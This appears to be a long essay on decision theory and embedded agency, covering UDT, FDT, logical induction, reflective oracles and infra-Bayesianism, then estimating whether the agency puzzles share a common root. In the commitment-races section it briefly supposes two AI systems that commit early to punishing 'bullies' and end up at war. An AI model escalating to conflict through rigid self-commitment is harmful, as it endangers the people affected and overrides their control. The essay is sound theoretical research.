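The Sleeping Beauty puzzle is a good example of recasting. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and make her forget the first waking. Some people say that when she wakes she should think the probability of heads is 1/2, and others say 1/3. Under UDT she only has to decide how to bet. If she wins $1 for each correct guess, always guessing tails is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 on average, and always guessing heads is worth 50 cents. If the experimenters pay her only once, however often they wake her, both are worth 50 cents. The disagreement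 about probability has become one about what she values. Dai once wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems", meaning problems about what to conclude from one's own existence and position. He later added that people do not have a great record of solving ethical problems.

Quantum immortality is the idea that if the world keeps splitting into branches, people will only experience the branches where they survive. A commenter objected that this problem doesn't need UDT, because any decision theory will do once people have decided which branches they care about. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood what a decision was, and had wondered whether it meant selecting the branch in which one's consciousness continues. UDT gave him a clearer answer, that deciding means settling what a program returns.

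Dai's idea does not address logical uncertainty because it assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates the consequences of each output. He acknowledged that this was a placeholder.

### Seven new problems

Dai's later assessment was much less hopeful. In 2023 he wrote *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, in which he said that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. Where there had been one major open problem, there were now at least seven:

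- People's values refer to themselves, and such values are unstable.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before they have thought.
- If anthropic reasoning depends on preferences, it is unclear where those preferences come from.
- A few causal agents can do better than the many UDT agents around them.
- Game theory becomes more confusing in general.
- Humans can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they could use UDT.
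- Nobody knows how to define what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not give.

Caring especially about yourself causes trouble when you can be copied. Suppose somebody will copy you tonight, and tomorrow one copy can pay $100 to give the other $10,000. If you think you are equally likely to become either, you now want that copy to pay, because the deal has an expected value of $4,950 to you, as in counterfactual mugging. But if the copy cares only about itself, it will refuse. A selfish person would therefore want to change their values before the copying. An agent with UDT avoids this problem because it has preferences only about how the whole world goes, but that is little help to humans, who seem to care especially about themselves.

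Commitment races are easiest to see in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares becoming updateless to making many such commitments at once. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, a crash −10, and both swerving 0. A driver who thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the other will see the commitment and swerve expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from committing, but if both drivers reason this way at the same moment, they crash.

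Thinking longer would help the drivers avoid the crash, but a driver who works out that the other will commit has to give way. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish bullies, but with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

An updateless agent faces the same difficulty in deciding what to learn from its own calculations. Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of π and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that has calculated the digit and updated on it will refuse to pay, but one that never updates on any calculation can't benefit from thinking. A researcher working with Demski on a version of UDT that handles such cases told Dai that they had again run into commitment races and the problem of logical counterfactuals.

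*Logical counterfactuals* are statements about what would happen if a program gave a different output. If a program S returns B, then "S returns A" is as false as 2 + 2 = 5, and in ordinary logic anything follows from it. The five-and-ten problem is one consequence. Every calculation in UDT requires such statements, so the difficulty of reasoning from them is more basic than the other problems. People hardly notice it in simple examples, because it seems obvious what Omega would have predicted.

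The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the puzzle about causal agents. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose 90 per cent of prisoners follow UDT and 10 per cent follow causal decision theory, and the police pair them at random without telling them who is who. If the UDT prisoners stay silent, they expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years, much less than the 5 years they would get if they all confessed. But the causal prisoners confess and expect only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years, so they have no wish to adopt UDT. Dai thought this removed one of the main arguments for it.

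In a comment below the essay, Dai explained that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed "to elegantly solve several problems at once": anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a copy of oneself, and Newcomb's problem. Nobody knew then that the remaining problems would stay open for so long. UDT did unify these four problems, but this should have been less impressive than it seemed. Three of them involve a policy that someone else can predict or share, so an idea that handled one was likely to handle the others. UDT turned the fourth, anthropic reasoning, into a question about values.

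### A philosopher's objections

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a close relative of UDT called *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible output, rather than what would happen if the agent performed each act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

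Schwarz thinks functional decision theory (FDT) gives absurd advice. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. An FDT agent refuses, because people known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed. He adds that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

The example is weaker than it looks, because he also assumes that the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose ruin costs $1 million and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability ε. A policy of refusing then costs 1,000,000ε dollars on average, and a policy of paying costs 1 − ε dollars. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about one time in a million. With a less reliable blackmailer, an agent that compares policies would pay the dollar too.

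His case *Procreation* is more troubling. You are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You believe your father followed FDT when he faced the same choice, so if FDT told people not to have children, you would probably never have been born. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while an agent who follows causal decision theory does not and is happy.

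Heighn replied in *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* that the comparison is unfair, because only the FDT agent has a father who reasons as she does. In Heighn's version, everyone's father used the same theory as his child. FDT agents are then miserable, but causal agents mostly don't exist. This comparison is symmetrical, but it favors FDT only if failing to exist counts as doing badly. Someone who already exists and is deciding what to do may not see why it should.

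This supports Schwarz's more general point that which theory "outperforms" the other depends on how we measure performance. Causal agents do better if we compare people already in a given situation, and FDT agents often do better if we also count which situations people get into, so choosing between these measures is very close to choosing between the theories.

Schwarz's most serious objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a value it does not have, without explaining how to work out what would follow. Mathematicians make such suppositions to derive contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Heighn set this part of the criticism aside as irrelevant. Dai listed the same gap under logical counterfactuals, and without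 a way to fill it, FDT and UDT give definite answers only where people already agree about what depends on what.

### Prices for unproved theorems

Three other ideas deal with difficulties that UDT assumed away. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is about uncertainty over mathematical facts. It describes a market in mathematical sentences, where a share pays $1 if its sentence turns out to be true. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Each day a computer proves more theorems, and programs buy and sell shares according to any pattern they detect.

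A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The main theorem is that a program can set prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit the market. The construction limits what each trader can bet, combines all the traders into one, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a negligible amount.

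Many good habits of reasoning follow from this. If no fast method can predict some very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" must approach 0.1, or a trader could profit by buying or selling shares in such sentences. The market also handles sentences about itself. Suppose a new sentence each day states that its own price that day is below 0.5. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling. The prices therefore approach 0.5, which removes liar-like paradoxes about a reasoner's own probabilities.

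Logical induction *recasts* logical uncertainty. It describes what good reasoning about unproved claims looks like in the long run, but real agents need good probabilities by a deadline, and the algorithm is much too slow to use. It also does not help much with the five-and-ten problem. If the market's prices wrongly imply that taking the ten-dollar bill would be a disaster, the agent never takes it. Bets about what would have happened are then never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting the error.

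The theory makes more progress on trust, because a logical inductor generally defers to its own later probabilities. Trusting a later self's choices is harder, and the proofs that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched in 2025 still needed strong assumptions.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how two equally powerful agents can model each other exactly, which logical induction does not explain. The agents use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if M itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

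This last provision prevents a contradiction. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make M output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed. The diagonal argument relies on swapping 0 and 1, which changes both values but leaves a probability of 1/2 unchanged.

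The main theorem is that such an oracle exists. Agents that use it to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player knows that the other shows heads half the time, and no better prediction is possible.

The version of AIXI that can consider environments containing agents like itself uses reflective oracles. Work in this direction continued in 2025, when Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor described a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to strategies in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from the same year, studies agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. It finds that these agents can cooperate in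 ways that agents who treat themselves as separate from the world can't.

Reflective oracles remove the lack of realizability when it arises because the agents are equally powerful. They don't help an agent that is too small to store a model of its world, because no program can fully replace the oracle.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is designed for agents too small to describe the whole world. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such assignments and can leave open whatever the agent doesn't understand. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows.

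The agent in the earlier example of a fair coin could consider only two hypotheses, that heads had a probability of 1/3 or of 2/3, and both were false. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the true hypothesis that the probability is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. It judges a bet by the worst average result in that range, which protects it when it doesn't know the probability but makes it turn down some good bets. If it can bet $1 on heads to win $3, the worst case is an average gain of 33 cents (1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1), so it bets. If it would win only $1.50, the worst case is an average loss of 17 cents, so it declines, although with a fair coin it would have gained 25 cents on average.

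The theory's central guarantees are about learning. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, even if incomplete, and the hypotheses are of a kind that can be learned, the agent will eventually do about as well on average as the true one guarantees. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy worked out when an agent can learn at a reasonable speed for a broad class of problems, but they did not address how much computation this would take.

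Infra-Bayesian agents can also take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent's hypothesis contains two possibilities, that Omega predicted one box and that it predicted two. A technical device gives infinite value to any outcome where the prediction is wrong, so such an outcome is never the worst case. Taking one box then guarantees $1 million, while taking both guarantees only $1,000.

Kosoy told Dai that within this approach all seven of his problems reduced to two questions, one about bargaining and the other about a version of the theory in which the agent is part of the physical world. In that version an agent can't prefer that an experience not happen, so it can't regard any life as worse than death. Kosoy disliked this consequence and suggested several ways to avoid it. Dai was not persuaded, and Kosoy came to agree that the problems were open and withdrew some of what she had said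 about bargaining. She still thought that progress since 2009 supported the intuition behind UDT. In her corrected account of the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, identical agents all cooperate, but agents that lower their demands at different speeds may all defect.

### Scores on the four embedded-agency puzzles

Dai's list only partly overlaps with the four puzzles in the previous section, so the ideas need separate grades on those.

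| Puzzle | UDT | Logical induction | Reflective oracles | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten problem | Untouched | Untouched | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lack of realizability | Untouched | Recast | Dissolved for equally powerful agents | Dissolved |
| Löbian obstacle | Untouched | Recast | Untouched | Untouched |
| Search that finds a searcher | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

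Reflective oracles and the standard form of infra-Bayesianism block the five-and-ten problem because they treat the agent's action as an input from outside the world, which restores the separation between agent and world that embedded agents lack. Infra-Bayesianism is graded *dissolved* for realizability because it identifies the mistaken assumption, that a useful hypothesis must describe everything, and shows how to reason without it. Someone who thinks an agent should not plan for the worst case could fairly lower that grade to *recast*.

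## Does the theme of embeddedness show that the agency puzzles are tractable?

Each idea researchers have tried on the agency puzzles has helped with some of them but not others. So Bensinger is hoping for an insight that nobody has had yet, and his main evidence for it is that the puzzles share a theme, which is much weaker evidence than a theory that already explains the facts.

### A theme is not a theory

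Newton's law of gravitation implied definite orbits, so astronomers could have found it wrong if the planets had followed different ones. This is why, on the surprise model, finding a unified theory that fits is evidence that the truth is unified. Embeddedness doesn't answer any of the agency puzzles, so it can't give a wrong answer. We can know that Emmy is part of her world without knowing how she should reason about the bill she won't take, or when she should trust a successor.

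Two lists of coin tosses with the same ten results are strong evidence that there was only one coin. Noticing a theme is more like noticing that both lists record coin tosses, which would be true whether there was one coin or two.

### From a theme to an estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much the discovery of a theme should change the odds on a common root:

P(one root | theme) / P(many roots | theme) = [P(one root) / P(many roots)] × [P(theme | one root) / P(theme | many roots)],

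where "theme" means that people have noticed one. The last fraction is the important one. It compares how likely people were to notice a theme if the puzzles have one root with how likely they were to notice one anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, that the puzzles have a common root. If people are three times as likely to notice a theme when there is a common root as when there isn't, the odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75/1.75 = 0.43. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.30 and the probability to 0.23.

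A common root makes the puzzles tractable only if people can find it and finding it resolves most of them. Suppose, again using invented figures, that people have a 0.3 chance of finding the root within twenty years if it exists, and that if they find it, there is a 0.5 chance that it resolves most of the puzzles.

| | Before noticing a theme | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one root | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
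| There is one root, and people find it | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| There is one root, people find it, and it resolves most of the puzzles | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.064 |

Even the higher ratio gives only about one chance in sixteen. Other people will prefer other figures, but they still have to multiply three of them. Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.8 ends up at 0.51.

Researchers could also solve the puzzles one at a time, so the chance of solving them is higher than the bottom row suggests. A common root does not by itself make the average puzzle easier. Suppose each of five puzzles needs its own insight, and researchers have an independent 0.2 chance of finding each one. On average, they will solve one puzzle. If all five need the same insight, and the chance of finding it is also 0.2, they will still solve one on average. But with separate insights they have a 0.0003 chance of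 solving all five and a 0.33 chance of solving none, while with a shared insight those chances are 0.2 and 0.8. A common root improves the average only if the shared insight is easier to find than the separate ones, perhaps because researchers can find clues to it in every puzzle.

The lack of a solution so far is also evidence. The full text of *Embedded Agency* appeared in November 2018 on LessWrong, a site where many of these researchers publish, according to the site's index *Agent Foundations*. If a root existed and had a one-in-ten chance of being found each year, the chance of eight years passing without it would be 0.9⁸ = 0.43, compared with 1 if there were no root. Eight years without a solution therefore more than halve the odds that there is a root this easy to find, which outweighs a ratio of 1.2 from the theme. They are much weaker evidence against a root that is hard to find,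 but such a root would not make the puzzles tractable.

### How easily would people notice a theme anyway?

Suppose a theme is so broad that 70 per cent of all puzzles about agents would fit it by accident. The chance that four unrelated puzzles all fit is then 0.7⁴ = 0.24. If puzzles with one root were certain to fit, then finding that all four fit would be 1/0.24, or about 4, times as likely if they shared a root as if they were unrelated.

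But nobody chose the theme in advance. If there were ten independent themes of this kind, and people would have found any of them striking, the chance that at least one covers all four unrelated puzzles would be 1 − 0.76¹⁰ = 0.94, so the ratio would be only about 1.07. With ten narrower themes, each fitting only one puzzle in five by accident, the ratio would still be about 60.

Embeddedness looks like a broad theme because it means dropping four assumptions at once, and because every real agent is part of its world. People could also have organised many of the same puzzles around self-reference or limited computing power.

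The ratio also falls if people choose puzzles because they fit a theme. Someone who starts with twenty puzzles and drops the six that don't fit will have fourteen that do, however many roots the puzzles have. This is only a small problem here, because MIRI chose most of the puzzles for an earlier agenda, without using embeddedness as a criterion. The main addition was subsystem alignment, which adds little to the case for a common root because conflicting goals can arise without embeddedness.

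Bensinger also mentioned more specific links between the puzzles, and these are better evidence than the theme. For example, Löb's theorem underlies both the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle. But a closer comparison of the puzzles suggested that they have at least three roots, which should lower anyone's estimate of the probability that they all share one. For the theme alone, a ratio near 1.2 seems more reasonable than 3, and at 1.2 the answer depends mostly on what people believed at the start.

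### Physics before Einstein, or biology before Darwin?

Commenters on *We are confused about agency* argued about that starting point. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI, wrote the essay, which LessWrong dates to February 2026. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared the theory of agency to physics before Einstein.

Wyeth is only about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word. To him it suggests that people lack even the right concepts. He thinks they probably have most of them already, spread across statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields that few people know well enough to connect. He compares agency to life, and counts evolution, genes made of DNA and the limits set by thermodynamics among life's general principles.

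Ngo answered that physicists before Einstein could have defended their concepts in the same way. Many equations involving space and time already gave accurate predictions, but the concepts still had to change. He thinks researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues to a better theory.

Wyeth made two good points in reply. First, Einstein seems to have started from a specific problem, that everyone measures the same speed of light however they are moving, so his example also supports working on specific problems. Second, Einstein comes to mind so easily because he replaced one elegant theory with another, which Wyeth thinks is unusual outside physics. Any list of remembered successes has the same bias. Ngo then accepted that his argument assumed a clean theory of limited agents exists.

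A former alignment researcher who writes as TsviBT criticised the comparison with life. Naturalists before Darwin also had a large literature with many shared concepts, but they were still missing the central idea. Wyeth replied that biology then lacked even a partial answer to basic questions like where species come from. He suspects that the theory of agency is already more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, though he says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure. But it is hard to tell from inside a field whether it lacks a major concept. TsviBT pointed out that a naturalist who had just learned Linnaeus's classification of species might also have thought that the confusion was over.

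The history of biology partly supports both of them. Natural selection is one idea that explains a huge range of facts, so a great insight is still possible in a subject with many mechanisms. But Darwin didn't know how parents pass on their traits, and natural selection alone doesn't explain how blood clots or how an embryo grows a hand. If agency is like life, the puzzles are more likely to have a common root, but finding it is less likely to resolve most of them.

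TsviBT also argued that messy details don't rule out a simple core. A laptop's operating system has to deal with a keyboard, a screen, a network and several kinds of memory, and no theory will make a full description of it short. But programmers built it in layers from a few powerful ideas, so it is much easier to understand than the same instructions would be without that structure. Wyeth worries that a theory of agency has no natural boundary. Agents invent theories, so a theory of agents tends to grow to include whatever a good agent would know. If it includes the rules of probability, it is hard to say why it should leave out the rest of statistics.

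They also disagreed about whether researchers can study the puzzles separately. Wyeth would rather aim directly at a particular problem, such as what it means to trust an AI system. TsviBT thinks this won't work because a capable mind can rewrite itself, and nobody can tell which of its parts will last unless they understand minds in general. If TsviBT is right, the puzzles depend on one another, which makes them harder to solve one at a time but doesn't make the general theory easier to find.

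### Momentum or fitness?

Ngo used to be on the other side of this argument. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. In ordinary mechanics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. An organism's fitness depends on its whole body, genes and surroundings, and no biologist can calculate it from a few basic traits.

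Ngo thought that intelligence was probably more like fitness, partly because human and animal minds are messy. He therefore doubted that there is an ideal decision theory, or a simple framework that describes all intelligence. The essay started a long argument, and according to the wiki, people don't agree on what the argument is about.

Demski agreed that rationality is closer to fitness, but he thought this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists can't write down the fitness of a particular goose, yet the theory of evolution still explains a great deal about geese. Demski wants a theory that does the same for agents.

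Kosoy defended the simpler view by comparing a human mind to one particular coastline. We don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but there can be a fairly simple theory of what coastlines planets tend to have. Likewise, the messiness of a human mind is weak evidence against a simple theory of minds in general. This is a good answer to Ngo's argument from messy brains, but it does not show that a simple theory exists, because some general subjects are complicated too.

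Another participant in the discussion was more worried about precision. Engineers can build many layers of technology on logic gates because the theory describes the gates' behavior almost exactly. Evolutionary theory supports conclusions one step away, such as that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, but errors accumulate over longer chains of reasoning. If each step is right with probability 0.9, a chain of ten steps is right with probability 0.35. The argument was about building AI systems, but it also applies to a cluster of puzzles. An imprecise theory of agency might resolve the puzzle it started from but give little help with puzzles several steps away.

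Ngo later restated his doubt by comparing rationality to fitness. Some organisms are fitter than others, but it is unclear what "perfect fitness" would be, and he thought perfect rationality may make no more sense. Demski partly agreed, saying that work on embedded agency takes the ideal of perfect rationality from older theories and tries to break it down. Logical induction, for example, describes how a limited reasoner improves over time rather than what a perfect one would believe.

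Ngo has since written that he now holds something very close to the view he once criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI, and vice versa. Since one well-informed person has held both views within a few years, nobody should be very confident about the starting probability, though his change of mind doesn't show which view is right.

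### Do limits on computing rule out a simple theory?

Wyeth has a more technical reason for doubting that limited agents have an elegant theory. In an earlier essay, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, he asks whether a theory's results depend on arbitrary choices in its definitions. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve the same problems whether it uses two symbols or twenty. But when time and memory are limited, details like this can matter.

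Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took this to its extreme by treating an agent as a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs its world. They asked which bits would give the best results. Wyeth sees no reason why the answer should be the same for every computer. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules, and the best agent there would probably look nothing like the best agent in our universe.

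Better methods can be more complicated. A commenter on Ngo's 2018 essay gave the example of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two 2-by-2 matrices, the usual method takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Volker Strassen's method, from 1969, takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions. Applied repeatedly to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1,074 million. Some later methods take even fewer steps for very large matrices but are far more complicated. If intelligence is similar, the best limited agents may be the hardest to describe.

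Kosoy replied that a simple theory of intelligence doesn't have to include the best method. Complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need, can show that a problem is hard without solving it. Its broadest categories also hardly depend on the computer. For instance, if the number of steps a program needs grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's size, the same is true on any ordinary computer, although the power may change. Similarly, there could be a simple theory of what limited agents can achieve, and many complicated ways for them to achieve it.

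This seems right, and Wyeth himself expects some general principles to apply to all agents. But such a theory would not resolve most of the cluster with one insight. Even if it explained exactly how well a small agent can model a large world, designers would still have to find a good way to build the model.

Wyeth's argument also applies to only some of the puzzles. The five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle don't depend on limited computing, so the difficulty of describing limited agents is no reason to expect their solutions to be messy. The five-and-ten problem also casts some doubt on his claim that expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents.

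In the earlier essay he goes further and doubts that some problems of embedded agency have precise solutions. He admits this may be wishful thinking, because he fears that the effort to make AI safe would be hopeless if he were wrong.

### Is agency one kind of thing?

*Agency is not a natural kind* argues that agents, unlike electrons, are not a well-defined kind of thing. If so, a common root for the agency puzzles would be more surprising. The paper compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, whether someone is the same person as before is really a question about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. The phrase "the same person" summarises those facts well in everyday life but may not in strange cases. "Agent" may likewise be a convenient summary of many separate processes.

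One commenter asked what standard the essay was using, since agency does as well as many concepts in biology on a relaxed view of natural kinds. Another thought that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept, at least for animals that can move, sense and handle things. But this commenter also thought that a utility function describing a real person's behavior would be at least as complicated as the human genome, and that some human choices would still be too inconsistent to fit it.

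In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, somebody gave Wyeth a long list and asked which items were agents. He accepted worms, ant swarms and the company Amazon, rejected evolution, and said a thermostat was either a very weak agent or not one. He regards agents as a cluster of similar things with no sharp definition.

This vagueness matters less for solving the puzzles than for applying the solutions more widely. The program that chooses between two bills is clearly an agent, and a solution to its problem would not depend on whether thermostats are agents too. But Ngo wants to apply the same principles to minds, companies and states. If "agent" covers very different processes, a solution for simple programs may be of little use for understanding the others.

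### What would change the estimate?

A solution to one puzzle that unexpectedly solved another would be much better evidence that the puzzles have one root than a shared theme is. Suppose the probability of finding such a solution is 0.5 if the puzzles have one root and 0.05 if they have many. Finding one would then multiply the odds of a single root by 10, raising a probability of 0.23 to 0.75.

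A solution to two puzzles would be convincing only if the puzzles were quite different and its inventor had not designed it for both. UDT's early successes met neither condition well. A treatment of the five-and-ten problem that also showed, without further assumptions, when an agent should trust its successor would be more convincing.

Several other results would also be informative:

- Someone might prove that any solution to one puzzle would provide a solution to another. Computer scientists often prove such links between problems before they can solve either.
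- A theory of limited agents might give useful results that hold for any ordinary computer. This would weaken Wyeth's main reason for doubt.
- One account of bargaining might work both for companies and for the parts of a single agent. This would support Ngo's claim about scale, and would connect subsystem alignment to the rest of economics and game theory.
- A complete solution to one puzzle might leave a closely related one as hard as before. That would be evidence of separate roots. Reflective oracles are a partial example, because they solve only one version of the realizability problem.

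Researchers could make such results more informative by writing down in advance which puzzles they expect a new idea to solve. Otherwise people may later redefine the cluster to include only the puzzles it solved.

Another good sign would be if people working on different approaches found that they needed the same new concept. For now the approaches remain varied. LessWrong lists writing from 2026 on AIXI, what to do after logical induction, predicting sequences of symbols, and treating agents as webs of beliefs.
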